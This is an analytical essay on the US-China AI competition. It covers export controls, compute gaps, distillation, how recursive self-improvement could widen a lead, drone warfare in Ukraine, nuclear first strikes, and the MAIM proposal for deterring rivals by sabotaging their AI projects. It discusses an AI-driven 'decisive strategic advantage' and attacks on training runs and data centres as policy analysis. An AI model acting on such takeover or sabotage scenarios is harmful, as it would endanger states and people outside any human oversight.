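Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter controls, calls the restrictions "incredibly successful".

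American companies have far more computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Part of this difference comes from money, since American companies could outspend Chinese ones even if both could buy the same chips.

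According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It thinks Chinese developers make up about half of that lead by copying American models through distillation. That leaves about six and a half months, which is close to Epoch AI's average.

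These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the controls lengthened the American lead. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so each doubling of the American advantage in computing adds a little over three months to the lead, before accounting for copying. If the controls halved the computing power that Chinese developers would otherwise have had, and copying still recovered half of the loss, they lengthened the lead by between one and two months. If they cut it to a quarter, they lengthened the lead by about three months. Nobody knows which estimate is closer, because that depends on how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls.

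The controls have therefore probably lengthened the lead, but measuring the lead can't prove this. Even if it has stayed the same or shrunk, it might have shrunk more without the controls.

If distillation stopped completely, the same estimate implies a lead of 13 months. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, and OpenAI reports similar success in hiding its models' reasoning. ChinaTalk doubts these measures will be enough. Chinese resellers offer access to American models through foreign proxies, and a model that writes software has to show its users the code and most of the steps it takes. The safeguards are therefore weakest for coding, where a lead would be most valuable because coding is the skill that matters most for hacking and AI research.

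Copying also means that a leader that delays its releases by a month loses less than a month of its lead. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. ChinaTalk compares the Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Part of the difficulty is that a month's lead is worth more when AI is improving faster.

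### What a lag of months amounts to

Suppose that a capability doubles every D months and the rival is L months behind. The leader's capability is then larger than the rival's by a factor of

2^(L/D)

With a lag of four months, the ratio is 2 if the doubling time is four months, and it rises to 4 if the doubling time falls to two months.

| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
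|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 11 | 128 |
| 9 months | 4.8 | 23 | 512 |

The difference between the two sides' AI capabilities can grow even when the ratio doesn't. The research organisation METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, in hours of skilled human work. Suppose the leader's model can do 16-hour tasks and the rival's can do 8-hour tasks, a difference of 8 hours. If both lengths double every four months, after a year they will be 128 and 64 hours, a difference of 64 hours.

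The size of the ratio depends on what it measures, and none of the ratios here measures military power. Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points between open and closed models in 2026 corresponds to a lag of four months, which is a ratio of 2 in task length if task length doubles every four months. By the estimates in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), gaining 8 points takes about 3.4 times as much training compute. For convenience, the paper also defines capability as the exponential of the index, which would make the same gap a ratio of nearly 3,000.

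AI also speeds up only part of what an army does. Suppose it takes ten minutes to spot a target, decide to fire and hit it, and four of those minutes go on analysis and decisions. Software that does this part twice as fast cuts the total to eight minutes, but even a hundredfold speedup would only cut it to just over six, because the shell still has to be loaded and fired.

In direct contests, however, a small advantage can matter a great deal. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of trading and law, where the better of two competing models may take most of the reward. Similarly, in combat, an interceptor that is slightly too slow to catch its target is useless.

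### When a lead feeds itself

AI now does some of the work of improving AI. If a better model speeds up development of the next one, the leader's progress accelerates first, and the ratio of its capability to a follower's grows even if the follower stays the same number of months behind.

In the example below, the leader's first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. The rival follows the same path four months later.

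| Months since the leader began | Leader's capability relative to the rival's |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 30 |

By month 20 the formula makes the leader's capability infinite, so in reality something has to slow the process down before then.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when such a process would give one project a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough of a lead to take control of the world. He thinks this depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish before the next one starts. If it takes decades, several projects will advance together, and if it takes months or years, either could happen. Bostrom thought the United States may have had such an advantage during its atomic monopoly and for some time afterwards. The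 Harmon committee doubted how much an atomic attack could achieve, which is evidence against the United States having had this advantage during the monopoly itself.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much AI must boost AI research for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. On their figures, methods that are 1% more efficient raise a model's score by about 0.065 points. If each extra point makes AI research 15% more productive, that gain raises productivity by about 1%, which is enough to produce another 1% improvement in methods. Each round of improvement is larger than the last if the boost exceeds 15% per point, but the process dies away at lower values unless somebody adds researchers or chips.

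The paper estimates the actual figure at about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers said in 2026 that the company's models had made them four times as productive, and the models had gained 16 points over the same period, which is about 9% per point, compounded. The paper considers the engineers' claim very likely too high. If their productivity had only doubled, the figure would be about 4%.

Feedback at 9% can still widen a lead. At that level, each 1% improvement leads to a further improvement of about 0.6%, which leads to another 0.35%, and so on. In the long run, a developer that adds 1% to its research effort from outside, such as by hiring or buying chips, gets methods about 2.5% better instead of 1%. The side with more chips therefore gains more from them than it would without the feedback, even though its progress can't accelerate by itself.

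The 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. They cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Both companies were judging their own products, and neither figure measures how much research has sped up.

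The acceleration could stop even if it starts, because new methods have to be tested on expensive computers and the easiest improvements may run out. Local opposition also led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. According to the paper, AI is likely to speed up narrow tasks first, such as software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A state might then gain a large lead in hacking but only a small one in running supply lines or training brigades.

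The evidence so far doesn't support planning for a lead that keeps growing, but it is too weak to rule one out. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence for the most important number in the calculation.

The table also assumes that the rival stays four months behind, but theft could close that gap in a day. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, China steals both methods and finished models but stays three to six months behind through 2028 because it lacks chips. If the United States had 16 times as much computing power as a rival that stole its best model, the rival would match it in quality but could run only about a sixteenth as many copies.

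### From a model to an economy and an army

Armed forces take time to retrain people and reorganise around a new capability, as they did with the aircraft carrier. Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist, makes a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks technologies with many uses, such as electricity and computers, change the balance of power mainly by spreading through an economy, so the country that adopts them most widely gains more than the one that invents them or dominates the new industry.

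In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States gained more in the long run by using machine tools and standard parts across many industries. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, and Ding's explanation is that American firms in many more industries used computers. In both cases he gives much of the credit to a large supply of ordinary engineers rather than a few outstanding ones.

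This kind of spread is slow. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and more than half by 1920. Owners had to redesign their buildings to get the full benefit. If AI follows the same course, a lead of seven months in the best model will matter much less than how many companies, ministries and military units can use a good one. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, also expects the spread of AI, rather than invention, to decide the competition.

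Ding's three historical cases leave room for other explanations, such as the size of the American market. His theory also concerns economic power over decades, so it is of little use for judging a war that starts next year. A hacking model needs no new factories, and the PHP flaws of October 2026 put organisations around the world at risk within hours. His argument is strongest for production, logistics and large armies, and weakest for attacks that use only software.

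### Drones in Ukraine

The war between Russia and Ukraine shows how quickly two armies under pressure can copy each other. The dates in the table are approximate, because both sides usually tested a weapon for months before using it in large numbers.

| Weapon | First user | Copied by the other side | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range attack drones | Russia, September 2022 | Regular Ukrainian strikes on refineries from early 2024 | Mobile gun teams; interceptor drones from 2025 |
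| Small drones flown by video link, in large numbers | Ukraine, 2023 | Russia, later in 2023 | Radio jamming |
| Drones controlled by optical fibre | Russia, August 2024 | Ukraine, first half of 2025 | Nets over roads |
| Interceptor drones | Ukraine, 2024 | Russia, 2025 | Faster and higher-flying targets |

Jamming led to drones controlled through optical fibre. A small attack drone normally sends video to its pilot and receives commands by radio, so a jammer can cut it off. In May 2023 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the British research institute RUSI, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, and jamming was a major cause. A fibre-controlled drone carries its signals through a thin glass cable that unwinds behind it as it flies. Jamming has no effect on it, but the spool adds weight and the cable can snag or break.

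Russia used these drones after Ukrainian troops crossed into its Kursk region in August 2024. By the following winter the drones were hitting vehicles on the main road that supplied those troops, and in March 2025 Ukraine lost most of the ground it held there. Russia also had more soldiers in the area, including thousands from North Korea, so the drones alone don't explain the result. Still, a lead of well under a year seems to have helped Russia retake territory that it kept after Ukraine got the same weapon.

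Interceptor drones lowered the cost of Ukraine's defence against Russian drones. A Russian long-range drone costs perhaps $35,000 and an American Patriot missile about $4 million, so Ukraine couldn't afford to use Patriots against every drone. If an interceptor drone costs $3,000 and one in three hits its target, each hit costs $9,000. In July 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky set a target of at least 1,000 interceptor drones a day. By then Russia was introducing jet-powered drones that were too fast for many interceptors to catch.

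AI has mostly helped with the last part of the flight, when software can hold a drone on its target after jamming cuts the link. Kateryna Bondar wrote in a CSIS report of March 2025 that this could raise the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of these ranges, the drones needed per hit fall from about seven to between one and two. A fivefold improvement of this kind did not break the deadlock at the front, partly because few drones had the software at first and partly because hitting a vehicle is easier than taking and holding a village.

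Copying was easy because both sides bought many of the same motors, cameras and circuit boards from China and recovered each other's wrecks. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the analyst Paul Scharre's argument that swarms let an army replace quality with quantity. If he is right, the side with more factories can make up for being behind. Neither side ever had a very large lead in AI, so the war is good evidence about small leads but not about a ratio of 30 to 1.

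### Nuclear weapons and the first move

A state that is losing a conventional war can still threaten nuclear retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) therefore distinguishes two kinds of advantage AI might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its rivals in most ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could disarm its rivals.

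They suggest several ways AI might lead to a monopoly. It could help find missile submarines or mobile launchers, or make missile defence far more effective. But the standard for success is extremely high. Suppose a rival has 200 warheads at sea and the leader destroys 95% of them in a first strike, leaving ten. If missile defences have a 90% chance of stopping each of those, independently of the others, there is still a 65% chance that at least one gets through.

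The leader would also have to build the sensors and interceptors, which takes years and is hard to hide. Meanwhile the rival could add missiles or decoys. It could also prepare to launch at the first warning, which would make an accidental war more likely. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may help those who hide as much as those who search, because it can produce convincing false signals. A lead of seven months is therefore very unlikely to remove a large nuclear state's ability to retaliate. A smaller arsenal with few submarines would be at greater risk.

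In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND consider whether very capable AI could give a large advantage to whoever has it first. One of their examples is a first cyberattack so complete that the victim can't respond with its own, which would be subnuclear dominance. They also warn that belief in such an advantage could be as important as the technology itself, since it may lead governments to race or attack, a point Van Evera made about 1914.

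A 2026 War on the Rocks commentary compares Mythos Preview to the atomic bomb, arguing that it would let almost anyone coerce others in ways that only strong governments could before. It acknowledges that scholars had long found that hacking rarely produces decisive political results, but argues that this finding no longer applies. It also cites Anthropic's expectation that others would match the model within six to 18 months. An open model matched it on one important test in under five months, and since then there have been costly attacks but no known case of a state giving way to one. The older finding has held so far, although no state is known to have used such a model at full strength in a war.

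### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to stop a rival's bid for a strategic monopoly by sabotaging it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If every major power knows that the others will disable a project they find too dangerous, none has much reason to start one. They argue that states are already in this situation, because AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect.

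The possible attacks, in order of escalation, are spying on developers' messages and devices, secretly interfering with training, openly launching cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, firing missiles at the buildings, and threatening targets unrelated to AI. According to the paper, missile strikes would probably be unnecessary, and a leader would gain little from putting its data centres underground. Construction would take three to five times as long, cost up to several hundred billion dollars and still leave the project vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

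MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, so a state can avoid it by not attacking. Sabotage under MAIM has to come before the rival succeeds, which makes it a limited form of preventive war, driven by the same commitment problem.

For the threat to work, a state must know when a project has become too dangerous. Suppose one large AI project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and a rival's spies recognise 80% of those but wrongly suspect 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 projects, they would suspect 40 real bids and 95 ordinary ones, so about 70% of their suspicions would be wrong. The crucial sign is whether AI research has begun to accelerate by itself, and even economists who study this openly find it hard to tell.

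Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, which would tell ordinary services from dangerous projects. They suggest that AI systems could do the inspecting and report only whether a site keeps to agreed limits, without revealing its secrets. They admit that this idea is speculative. It would also require an agreement on inspection like the one the United States and the Soviet Union failed to reach in 1946.

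Sabotage could also escalate. To reduce this risk, the paper proposes agreeing on an escalation ladder in advance, building data centres far from cities and preferring cyberattacks to missiles. It also notes that training often fails for ordinary reasons, so a secret attack may pass for an accident. That makes retaliation less likely, but it also weakens deterrence, because a state that blames a faulty chip learns nothing about its rival's willingness to attack. A government that does suspect sabotage may also blame its rival for real accidents.

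Past cases give mixed evidence on whether threats or sabotage would be enough. The paper notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Stuxnet, which the paper offers as a model for secret sabotage, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's roughly 9,000 centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and was soon enriching more uranium than before. An AI project might be more fragile, since a six-month delay could erase its whole lead, but the saboteur would still have to be ready to attack again.

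Dispersed computing would make repeated attacks harder. If a project needs one enormous data centre, an attack with an 80% chance of success is a serious threat. If the project can continue at any one of ten sites, the attacker has to disable all ten, and the chance of that is about 11% if the attacks succeed or fail independently. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that the largest projects still depend on a few huge sites, but this holds only while training needs so much computing power in one place. They can also reply that a state could threaten other targets instead, but that would escalate the dispute towards the wider war that the proposal is meant to prevent.
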